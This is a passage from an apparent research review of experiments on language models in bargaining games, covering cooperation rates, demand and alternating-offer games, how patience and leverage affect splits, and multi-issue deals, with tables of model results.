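Models' demands in cross-play stayed within the same range however often they cooperated in other games. Affonso measured cooperation in ten games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates ran from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in negotiation are separate traits.

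The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Affonso makes the point about models that cooperate 70 per cent of the time, but the only four such models are Anthropic's large ones, and none of them took part in cross-play, where the most cooperative model was Gemini 3 Flash, at 57 per cent. The comparison between developers also suggests the opposite, since Anthropic's models cooperated most on average and demanded less than OpenAI's newest, which include the two least cooperative models in the study. The result is still a reason not to infer a model's demands from its behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody has shown a reliable link in either direction.

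Cooperation also changed sharply between generations. It fell in OpenAI's "Mini" models from 50 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 39 (GPT-4.1 Mini) to 6 (GPT-5 Mini), and rose in Google's "Flash" models from 8 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 29 (2.5) to 57 (3). The two companies' larger models did not follow these trends. GPT-4.1 cooperated 54 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23 per cent and GPT-5.4 48 per cent, while cooperation fell from 56 per cent in Gemini 3 Pro to 36 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's four large models stayed between 69 and 72 per cent across two versions.

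Affonso gives no comparable series for demands. If demands change as much between versions as cooperation does, a finding about how one version divides a pie may not hold for the next. The estimates for the large models are also imprecise because they come from single trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 36 per cent, for instance, has a confidence interval from 26 to 46.

### When the game offers another cue

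Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the obvious answer is something other than an equal split. In the Bargaining Table, two players sit at different squares of a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two. If they agree on a disc, the player it was assigned to gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. With k discs there are 2^k equilibria, one for each way of dividing the discs, and a natural way to choose among them is to give each disc to the nearer player.

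The researchers matched GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of university students from an earlier experiment. They also scored a program that claims every disc and a cooperative one that follows the nearest-player rule.

| Blue player | Orange player | Blue's payoff | Orange's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Student | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
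| Student | GPT-oss-120B | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 |
| Cooperative program | Student | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims everything | Student | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Claims everything | Claims everything | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

The orange seat has a slight advantage. Orange got about 54 per cent of the total when two students played, 55 per cent when the model played orange, and 52 per cent when the model played blue. The model hardly changed how the two sides divided the total, but it raised the total by avoiding disputes. It earned less than the program that claims everything, which did well because the students often gave way. A model trying to maximize its own payoff would have taken more from these opponents.

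### Taking turns

In alternating-offer bargaining, a player who rejects an offer can make a counteroffer. Shapira and colleagues had their 13 models play this game under 384 sets of rules. The sets differed in the two discount factors (0.8 to 1), the sum (100 dollars to a million), whether a twelve-round deadline applied, whether the players knew each other's discount factors and whether they could send messages with their offers. The models played about 33,700 games and made 92,800 decisions, or about 2.75 per game. A game that ends with the first offer takes two decisions and any longer game takes at least four, so at least six in ten games must have ended with the first offer.

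Shapira and colleagues report fairness and efficiency as differences from a baseline, not as average splits. Hiding the discount factors raised their fairness score by 3 to 4 points out of 100, and allowing messages raised it by 1 to 2. The symmetry argument predicts the first effect, because players who don't know which of them is more patient are in the same position.

A score just a few points below perfect can reflect a noticeably unequal split. A score 4 points below perfect corresponds to a 60–40 split, and one 8 points below corresponds to about 64–36.

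In Shapira and colleagues' alternating-offers games, efficiency was 3 to 4 points lower with a deadline, but fairness barely changed, although they write that longer play consistently improved both. The deadline may still have made some deals less equal. A game without a deal counts as perfectly fair, so extra failures would raise the average fairness score and hide the change.

A known last round affects how some models play other games. In Affonso's cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine but never in round ten, the last round, after which nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten.

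The 13 models earned similar amounts from alternating offers. Nearly all of them earned within 3 points of what Gemini 1.5 Flash earned in the same role, but OpenAI's o3-mini earned 7 points less when it made the first offer. People's earnings differed far more from Gemini's. Shapira and colleagues recruited 3,405 people for their three families of games, all playing against Gemini 1.5 Flash. People who made the first offer earned almost 7 points more than Gemini did in that role, and people who went second earned 17 points less.

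Shapira and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the pull of the first number on the final deal. When the model opened against a person, its first offer and final payoff had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.18 when a person opened against the model. The explanation is plausible, but people accepting the opening offer would also produce a high correlation, because that offer becomes the final deal. Anchoring in the usual sense would show up in the counteroffers of people who rejected the opening offer.

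### A three-stage game with GPT-5.4

The most precise evidence on a recent large model comes from *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026). In this experiment, run in a University of Osaka laboratory in March 2026, 78 people divided 100 points, some with each other and some with GPT-5.4. Player 1 makes an offer, player 2 can refuse it and make a counteroffer, and player 1 can refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal multiplies the value of the points by 0.6 for player 1 and by 0.4 for player 2. Player 1 does have the last word, but by then the 100 points are worth only 36 to her.

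Under backward induction, player 1 offers next to nothing at the last stage and keeps points worth 36. At the second stage player 2 must therefore offer her 60, which is worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 to her. He keeps 40, which is worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to him. So at the first stage player 1 needs to offer only 16, and she keeps 84.

GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games. The other seven offers were each 16, 36 or 64, so it never proposed an equal split. People offered other people 41.7 on average and chose exactly 50 in 27 of 130 games. They offered GPT-5.4 less, 38.2 on average. Almost none of the people offered 16.

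The model may offer 40 because it reproduces the human average, which is also about 40 per cent in ultimatum games. It may instead stop reasoning one step early. If player 2 refused and took all 100 points at the second stage, they would be worth exactly 40 to him, so an offer of 40 matches the most he could hope for by refusing. Or the model may turn the discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4 into shares of 60 and 40. All three explanations predict the same offer for the one pair of discount factors used.

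As player 2, GPT-5.4 accepted 84 per cent of people's opening offers. When it refused, it offered the person 58 or 59 points on average, close to the 60 given by backward induction. That left about 42 points for itself, worth 17 after the delay, and in 40 of 41 cases it had turned down an offer worth more than its counteroffer would bring. People also refuse offers at a loss to themselves, and economists usually read this as punishment for unfairness. Poor planning seems at least as likely an explanation for GPT-5.4's refusals, because its counteroffers were so generous.

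Fu and colleagues also varied who benefited from the model's points. When its earnings could go to another participant, people accepted 98 per cent of its offers below 50, compared with 86 per cent when the points went to nobody, but they did not offer it significantly more. The first mover took 62 per cent of the realised payoffs when people played GPT-5.4 and its points went to nobody, and 58 per cent when people played each other.

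### How far the preference for equal splits goes

The evidence suggests that language models seldom ask for much more than half when the other side can ask too. It isn't strong enough to show that they prefer equal splits in any of these games. Even the narrower claim doesn't cover the ultimatum game, where some models keep nearly everything, or self-play between copies of some developers' models, where one seat does better than the other.

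The claim that models split equally holds best for the sixteen models in Affonso's cross-play, whose average demands were at or below half. For Anthropic's models, it holds only in the sense that both sides get the same amount. When two players each take 36 tokens, more than a quarter of the surplus is lost, and the people they bargain for would both have preferred 50. In the Osaka game, GPT-5.4 consistently splits 60–40 in its own favour when it goes first. None of these studies had two of the largest models play the demand game against each other, so whether they would each demand half is unknown.

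Focal points explain part of the pattern, since they predict half when the players look alike and a different share when they don't. That fits the fairer deals between players who couldn't see each other's discount factors, and the 40 from GPT-5.4. Focal points don't explain demands of 32 to 41 in a symmetric game, where the focal demand is 50. Fear of a clash might explain those demands. An experimenter could test this by paying both players 30 tokens whenever their demands clash, which would make asking for 50 much less risky but leave the equal split at 50 each. A model that asks for less out of caution should then raise its demand, while one that does so out of habit should not.

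## Does a stronger bargaining position win a larger share?

In the largest experiment on patience, the more patient side got more, but its lead was far smaller than theory predicts. The three-stage game in Osaka gave a similar result. When GPT-5.4 moved first, it was the more patient player, and backward induction gave it 84 of the 100 points, but it proposed to keep only 60. Researchers have done fewer tests of the other classic source of bargaining strength, a better disagreement payoff (what a player gets if there is no deal), and the models in those tests mostly ignored or misjudged it.

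### An early fit to Rubinstein's formula

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over the price of one item, with the seller always making the first offer. To test Rubinstein's formula, they told both agents the seller's cost and the buyer's value. They described patience in words and gave no discount factors. Some pairs were told they were patient, and others that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price", with similar wording adapted for the buyer.

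Under the formula, the seller's share depends only on the two discount factors, so it should stay the same as the surplus grows. Deng and colleagues fixed the cost at $1,000 and raised the buyer's value from $1,000 to $2,900. From $2,000 upwards, the seller's share stayed around 78 per cent for the impatient pairs and 63 per cent for the patient ones. When both players have the same discount factor d, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + d), so these shares imply discount factors of 0.28 and 0.59.

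The direction is right, since going first should matter less when both sides can wait. But the fit proves little, because each discount factor comes from a single share, and any share between half and the whole pie corresponds to some discount factor between 0 and 1. A seller that always took three quarters of whatever was available would also have a constant share. The sentence about settling for a lower price is an instruction to concede, so the impatient pairs may have just followed it. Deng and colleagues also never paired a patient agent with an impatient one, where the formula predicts large differences.

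Knowledge affected an agent's share more than patience did. When both agents were busy but only the buyer knew both figures, the seller's share fell from 78 per cent to about 50 per cent.

### Nine models and a buyer with a secret

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied the two sides' patience separately by writing it into the prompts as numbers. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it to consumers at $60. They bargain over the number of units and the total payment. Consumer demand averages 80 units for half of the buyers and 40 for the other half, and only the buyer knows which average applies.

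A unit costs half its retail price, so it is worth ordering only if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore the average demand, which is 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one. Allowing for the risk of unsold stock, the surplus is about $2,161 with a high-demand buyer and $961 with a low-demand one. A high-demand buyer has a reason to pose as a low-demand one, because a seller who believes the surplus is small will settle for less.

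The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Both prompts include the two discount factors and the formula for calculating the final payoff from profit and delay.

Liang and Xu used a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu to compute this game's equilibrium as a benchmark. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best available given its beliefs, and each player updates its beliefs correctly as offers arrive. When the buyer opens, its offer reveals its type and the seller accepts at once. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that ends the game in round two. The game lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

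The study covers 9,840 negotiations. In 2,160 of them, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself, 15 times under each of 16 conditions. Another 1,920 paired different models, and the rest varied the set-up.

In self-play, the models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus before discounting for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as many as in equilibrium. With the discount factors in the prompts, this delay cut the captured surplus to 66 per cent of the maximum, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium. The three largest models wasted the least surplus before discounting but took the most rounds, averaging 3.25.

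Games lasted just as long when the buyer opened as when the seller did. Sellers' opening proposals may explain part of the delay, since they averaged 60.5 units, which is halfway between the two best orders and suits neither kind of buyer. Buyers' first orders were close to the right size, and in the games they opened, the two sides mostly had the quantity settled but kept haggling over the price.

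Some agreements lost money for one side, although the prompts forbade accepting a loss. This happened in 36 per cent of GPT-4o mini's deals, 20 per cent of Qwen2.5 14B's, and under 3 per cent for each of the other seven models. In one case, a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and expected a small profit. The units would bring in $2,400 if all of them sold, but the expected revenue was $2,161. A side that loses money has a negative share, so the averages for the two weakest models are less reliable than the others.

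### How far announced patience moved the split

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share in the models' deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

When buyer and seller are equally patient, the models' deals match the equilibrium. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should halve its share, but the share hardly changed. Lowering it to 0.4 reduced the buyer's share by 11 points instead of the predicted 38. When the seller was impatient instead, the buyer gained 19 points, compared with a predicted 40. The models would produce roughly these results if they split the surplus evenly by default and somewhat favored the stronger side when the other was clearly weaker.

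The models responded even less to who went first. Both prompts include an explicit statement that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder, yet buyers got 54 per cent when they went first and 53 per cent when they didn't.

The models' use of secrecy also suggests that they were not reasoning carefully about patience. Liang and Xu had another language model classify each buyer's messages and private reasoning. As theory predicts, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones more often (about 14 per cent of their turns) than low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones (about 1 per cent). Theory also predicts more posing when the buyer is impatient, because the seller can then extract more from a buyer it knows has high demand. But high-demand buyers posed in 18 per cent of turns when both sides were patient and in 9 per cent when the buyer's discount factor was 0.4.

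Liang and Xu report that announced patience explains 90 per cent of the variation in surplus division that their design produced, but the design produced only a small part of the total variation. Their regression had four factors: patience, the buyer's type, who opened, and whether the model was a flagship, a mid-tier or an older baseline model. Together, the four account for about 15 per cent of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience alone accounts for about 14 per cent.

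The regression has no term for the developer or the individual model. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the choice of model accounts for about a fifth of the variation across all agreements, twice as much as patience does. Most of that fifth comes from Qwen3-Max.

### Which model sits in which seat

The next table gives the buyer's average share when each model bargained with itself.

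| Developer | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 38% | GPT-5 mini: 42% | GPT-4o mini: 40% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 54% | Gemini 3 Flash: 51% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44% | 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91% | Qwen3 32B: 67% | Qwen2.5 14B: 53% | 70% |

The 30-point gap between OpenAI's and Alibaba's averages is as large as the gap between the best and worst patience settings for the buyer. But results vary widely among Alibaba's models, and only Qwen3 32B is close to the company's 70 per cent average.

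Liang and Xu found the same ordering of developers when they had the agents exchange only numbers instead of messages, and again when they removed discounting from the game. They cannot say what causes the ordering, but they argue that it counts against assistant training as the sole explanation, since all three developers train their models to be agreeable assistants and the results lean in different directions.

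The buyer's share in self-play depends on both how well a model buys and how well it sells. Pairing the three flagship models with each other separates the two. Each figure in this table is again the buyer's share, and the diagonal repeats the self-play results.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
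| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got the largest share of the surplus from every seller when it was buying and conceded the largest share to every buyer when it was selling. Both results are reflected in the buyer's 91 per cent share when Qwen3-Max bargained with itself. GPT-5.2 was the weakest buyer of the three models but sold about as well as Gemini 3 Pro.

Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest buyer in these pairings because it averaged 67 per cent against the other two models, while Qwen3-Max averaged 60. The comparison is uneven because Gemini 3 Pro's average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max never bought from itself in cross-play. Qwen3-Max did better whenever the two bought from the same seller. It also took more than four rounds to buy from either rival, and the delay reduced what it gained on price. Across both roles,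 Gemini 3 Pro won the most, with 57 per cent of the surplus against 49 for GPT-5.2 and 44 for Qwen3-Max.

Bargaining position still mattered in these games. Across the pairings of flagship models, the buyer got 81 per cent of the surplus when it was the patient side and 46 per cent when the seller was. That is a difference of 35 points, whereas swapping which of two flagships was the seller made a difference of 7 to 18 points. GPT-5.2 took more than GPT-5 mini did from the same opponent, whether buying or selling.

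### Patience as a setting in the prompt

In Rubinstein's model, a player's discount factor measures how much the player loses from delay and determines how hard the player can bargain. A firm that sends a language model to bargain for it can separate the two, because it can write any discount factor into the prompt. A round of messages takes seconds, while the firm's actual loss from delay depends on things like human review and approval procedures. Liang and Xu call the discount factor in the prompt strategic patience and the firm's actual loss from delay economic patience.

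Suppose a buyer with a real discount factor of 0.7 faces a seller with 0.9, and the buyer makes the first offer. If the prompts give these values, Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer 27 per cent. If they give 0.9 for both sides, the buyer gets 53 per cent. In theory the players agree in the first round, so the buyer loses nothing to delay despite its real impatience, and every firm should claim as much patience as it can get the other side to believe.

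Language models don't agree in the first round, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to the firm at the firm's real discount rate. Negotiations lasted 3.4 rounds on average when both sides' discount factors were 0.9, against 2.6 when the buyer's was 0.4. A firm that makes its agent sound patient may therefore win a larger share but lose more from the delay than it gains.

To see which effect is larger, Liang and Xu set the discount factor in one side's prompt to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They then valued each outcome using the firm's real discount factor.

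| Firm's real discount factor | Sellers: best setting on average | Buyers: best setting on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 for all nine models | 0.9 for four models, lower for five |
| 0.7 | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

Sellers mostly gained from sounding as patient as possible. Liang and Xu advise a seller whose real discount factor is 0.9 to use 0.9 in the prompt, but they tested no higher value, so a seller might have done better with 0.95.

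Results for buyers are mixed, and several models did better when the prompt understated their patience. GPT-4o mini gained $278 per negotiation that way and GPT-5 mini gained $234, compared with an average surplus of about $1,560. This may be because, on average in the earlier table, buyers with a prompted factor of 0.7 got the same share as buyers with 0.9, finished about a third of a round sooner, and reached agreement more often.

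The dollar figures are probably too high. Liang and Xu ran 15 negotiations per setting in each condition and picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so some of each gain is luck. A separate statistical test does show that the setting affects payoffs.

The other side's response is a bigger uncertainty. Both agents received the discount factor as a fact about the game. In a real deal, a seller's agent would hear only a claim that the buyer is in no hurry, and the buyer's firm could be adjusting its agent's prompt at the same time. If both firms claimed 0.9, the theory predicts that they would return to a nearly equal split, but after longer talks.

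### When strength is part of a story

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so the surplus was $10,000 and an equal split meant a price of $230,000. They tested four of OpenAI's smaller models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

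In the plain version of the game, people in an earlier experiment settled at a median of $230,000. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the entire surplus. o4-mini settled at $226,300 and GPT-4.1 nano at $228,500.

Shah and colleagues then wrote six versions in which one or both sides were strong or weak. A strong seller has plenty of interest from buyers and no need to sell soon, while a weak one wants to sell "come what may" during a recession. A strong buyer has several similar houses to choose from, and a weak one has young children, a cramped apartment and no other leads. The next table shows the seller's share of the surplus, calculated from the median prices, for the prompts that also described the house and recent sales nearby.

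| Scenario | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 75% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| Weak seller | 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Strong buyer | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Weak buyer | 88% | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Both strong | 50% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Both weak | 88% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o mini gave the buyer everything in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1 nano gave the seller nearly everything. o4-mini's sellers did far better when they were desperate than when they were strong. GPT-4.1 mini came closest to a sensible pattern. Its sellers got more from a weak buyer than from a strong one, but it treated strong and weak sellers alike. Without the details about the house, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini settled at $225,000 in every scenario.

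Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignore leverage. The prices support that for most of these models, but the conclusion is too harsh given the experiment's design. In bargaining theory, a good alternative strengthens a seller by raising the lowest price she would accept, as the second customer's offer did for the lamp seller. But in all six scenarios, the seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. An agent that considered only those limits could reasonably settle at $230,000 every time.

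The lack of urgency in the strong versions should still have given some advantage. No reading of the rules explains why a seller gets 13 per cent when strong and 100 per cent when weak.

The prompts also give the buyer a target price of $225,000, which is the seller's minimum. Buyers in the plain game opened at that price, and a model that treats the target as its goal has little reason to consider anything else. Shah and colleagues have no human results for the six scenarios, so it is unknown how much people would respond to the same stories.

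### Why patience worked in one study and leverage failed in the other

Liang and Xu expressed bargaining strength as a number in the payoff formula, which made explicit that waiting reduced one side's payoff more. Shah and colleagues described it in a story, so a model would have had to work out what a recession or a crowded apartment is worth in dollars. They also told the story to only one side. In Rubinstein's model, a player gains from patience because the other side knows about it, so a buyer who has not been told about the seller's strong position has no reason to concede earlier.

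Wording can change the price, as Deng and colleagues found in their experiment with busy agents. But their prompt explained what being busy meant for the price, and both sides had the same description.

Experiments with deadlines suggest that giving a model a clear cue when it decides matters more than whether the cue is a number. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of models had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud. The version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT closed 12 deals out of 300 when it read the time limit only once, at the start, and 97 when every message came with the seconds remaining. A repeated line saying that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency led to still more deals, although it contained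 no number. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of minutes, the model closed 98 to 100 per cent of deals.

Sehgal and colleagues report whether the two sides agree, but not who got more. Their results show that a model can be told about time pressure and fail to act on it until the prompt mentions it again. A model may likewise fail to act on a story about a recession in the first paragraph of a prompt unless the prompt repeats it.

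The effect also depended on the model. The countdown raised GPT-4.1's closing rate from 45 to 72 per cent but left Claude Sonnet 4.5's near zero. The two bargaining studies used different models, too. The four OpenAI models in the house sale were all small, while Liang and Xu included flagship models from three developers. Capability is unlikely to fully explain the studies' different results, because patience also changed the split within Liang and Xu's baseline tier, which includes GPT-4o mini, the only model in both studies.

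The results also differed in how much they could change. GPT-4o mini's house buyers already got the entire surplus in the plain game, so a stronger position could not raise their share. Only the strong-seller and weak-buyer versions could have lowered it, and neither did.

Only one of Bin Tareaf's twelve ultimatum responders adjusted correctly when the rules stated a payoff for refusing. Liang and Xu kept both sides' disagreement payoffs at zero throughout, so their evidence that a stronger position wins a larger share applies only to strength that comes from patience.

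## How do language models divide deals that cover several issues?

A job offer or a lease has several terms, unlike a sale in which only the price is open, and the terms the parties choose determine how much surplus there is to divide. Language models bargaining over such deals nearly always reach an agreement, but they often miss terms that would have left both sides better off.

### Trading one issue for another

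Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B. Agent 2 gets 1 point for each unit of A and 2 for each unit of B.

| Division | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good split in half | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| All of A to agent 1, all of B to agent 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| All of A and half of B to agent 1, the rest to agent 2 | 250 | 100 | 350 |
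| Everything to agent 1 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Going from the first row to the second, each agent gives up 50 units that it values at 1 point each and receives 50 that it values at 2. Negotiators call it logrolling when each side concedes on the issue it cares less about and gets its way on the other. The example comes from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which proposes an experiment and predicts that models will settle for the first row because it looks fair.

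Moving from the first row to the second creates value. Moving from the second to the third only claims value for agent 1, and it lowers the total, because agent 1 gains 50 points and agent 2 loses 100. The third row is still on the Pareto frontier, since no further exchange of goods would help one agent without hurting the other. If the agents could also pay each other, they could choose the second row and have agent 2 pay agent 1 the equivalent of 50 points, which would leave agent 1 as well off as in the third row and agent 2 better off. When such payments are possible, only the divisions with the largest total are on the frontier, so researchers usually measure the value created as a fraction of the largest possible total.

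An agent's percentage share is a poor measure of how well it did unless the total surplus is also known. For example, 46 per cent of 400 points is 184 points, while 60 per cent of 300 is only 180.

Logrolling is hard because neither side can see the other's points. If agent 1 admits that it mostly wants A, it makes the good trade possible, but it also shows agent 2 what to hold back. Agent 2 could then pretend to want A too and demand a large concession for giving it up.

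### How much of the pie two copies find

*PieArena* includes SnyderMed, a job-offer case in which an employer and a candidate settle several terms at once. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business students negotiate it at the end of a negotiation course. On average, the students' deals were worth 87.4 per cent of the largest possible pie. Each of 13 language models then played both sides of the same case.

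The researchers started with 326 chat models and mostly kept those that could walk away from a negotiation when no deal would benefit both sides and could complete the SnyderMed case. An average chat model would therefore probably do worse than the models tested.

They also ran each model with scaffolding, extra software that makes the model work through set steps before it replies. One part tracks what the other side seems to want, and another sets goals and tactics for the round. The table gives the total pie as a fraction of the maximum.

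| Negotiators | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Student pairs | 0.874 | – |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without scaffolding, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, and the last four models in the table did significantly worse. With scaffolding, no model did significantly worse. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 20 per cent of the possible pie without scaffolding and about 10 per cent with it. GPT-5 gained only one point, as it had little room to improve.

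Weak arithmetic could explain why some models miss good trades, since a negotiator that can't add up its own points can't tell which packages are better. In games between different models, GPT-4.1 calculated correctly 5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Grok 3 was right only 15 per cent of the time, but on its own it did about as well as the students, and with scaffolding it did as well as GPT-5. A rough sense of which terms matter most to each side may be enough to find the main trades.

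More capable models generally waste less of the available surplus. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covered more than 30 models and three other negotiation games. But a strong model can still fall well short in a particular case, as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

### Few deals are both efficient and fair

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a test with 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. The agents see product pictures and descriptions and bargain over price and several other terms, such as lease length or return policy. Neither side sees how the other scores the terms. A deal counts once both sides propose the same contract.

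With fast delivery, the lamp from the first section costs the seller 42 and is worth 66 to the buyer, so the largest possible surplus is 24. In AgenticPay, Liu and colleagues divide each side's surplus by this maximum. The two fractions add up to 1 on the frontier and to less than 1 below it. They count a deal as efficient if it comes within about 0.05 of the frontier, and as fair if the two fractions have a product of at least 0.20. An equal split of the whole surplus gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

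This standard of fairness is lenient. A deal on the frontier meets it with any split from 28–72 to 72–28, so the lamp with fast delivery would pass at any price between about 48.60 and 59.40. The lamp with slow delivery at a price of 50 splits the gains equally but fails, because its total gain is only 20 out of a possible 24.

Even so, no model's deals were both close to the frontier and fair more than 8.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 8.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Claude's deals were close to the frontier more often than GPT-5.4's (21.2 per cent against 14.5 per cent), but about three in five of Claude's near-frontier deals were too lopsided to count as fair. The average share of the maximum surplus captured ranged from 57 per cent for InternVL3-38B, an open-weight model, to 67 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

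These figures combine 40 tasks in which one buyer faces one seller with 120 in which several buyers or sellers compete. For the competitive tasks, Liu and colleagues take the maximum from the best possible pairing of buyer and seller, so a buyer who settles with the second-best seller falls short of the frontier however good their contract is. Competition also gives the side with more choices a stronger position, so bargaining theory would predict lopsided splits in many of these tasks.

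Liu and colleagues report overall scores separately for the two kinds of task, so these scores allow a cleaner comparison. A score of 100 means an equal split of the full surplus in the first round. Any valid first-round deal gets at least 20, even if one side gains nothing.

| Model (both sides) | All tasks | One buyer, one seller | Competing buyers or sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 47.3 | 40.6 |
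| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 31.5 | 20.0 |

The three leading models score low even in one-to-one bargaining, so the choice of partner explains little of their shortfall. Gemini scores 47.3 in one-to-one bargaining, about what it would get from an equal split of three fifths of the possible surplus.

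GPT-5.2 captured 92 per cent of the pie in *PieArena*, while the newer GPT-5.4 did much worse in AgenticPay, so the difference probably lies in the tests. AgenticPay's agents have to read images, and they agreed quickly. GPT-5.4 took an average of 4.5 rounds out of a possible 20. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite also proved in 1983 that when valuations are private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee an efficient result if each side acts in its own interest, so even ideal negotiators would fall short of the maximum.

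### Agents that know what the other side wants

Models may miss trades because they can't tell what the other side cares about. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling them helps, using a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, interior and warranty. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both buyer and seller, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. They randomly set how much each side cared about each term. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

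The table shows average results from 100 negotiations per condition with the Qwen model. A score of 0 is the point at which a party would walk away, and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

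When only the seller had the list of what the buyer wanted most, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, even though a seller with this information should be able to charge more for those items. The buyer's gain is more than three times its margin of error, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. Buyers gained almost nothing from being informed themselves.

The scores cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, and more negotiations failed when only the seller had the list. If failures count as zero, giving only the seller the list lowers the seller's average score from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's at about 0.56.

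The agents did take in the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract beliefs about the other side from the agents' written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's five most important terms were right more than 70 per cent of the time, much more often than uninformed buyers' beliefs. Informed sellers learned more slowly than informed buyers but also did better than uninformed sellers.

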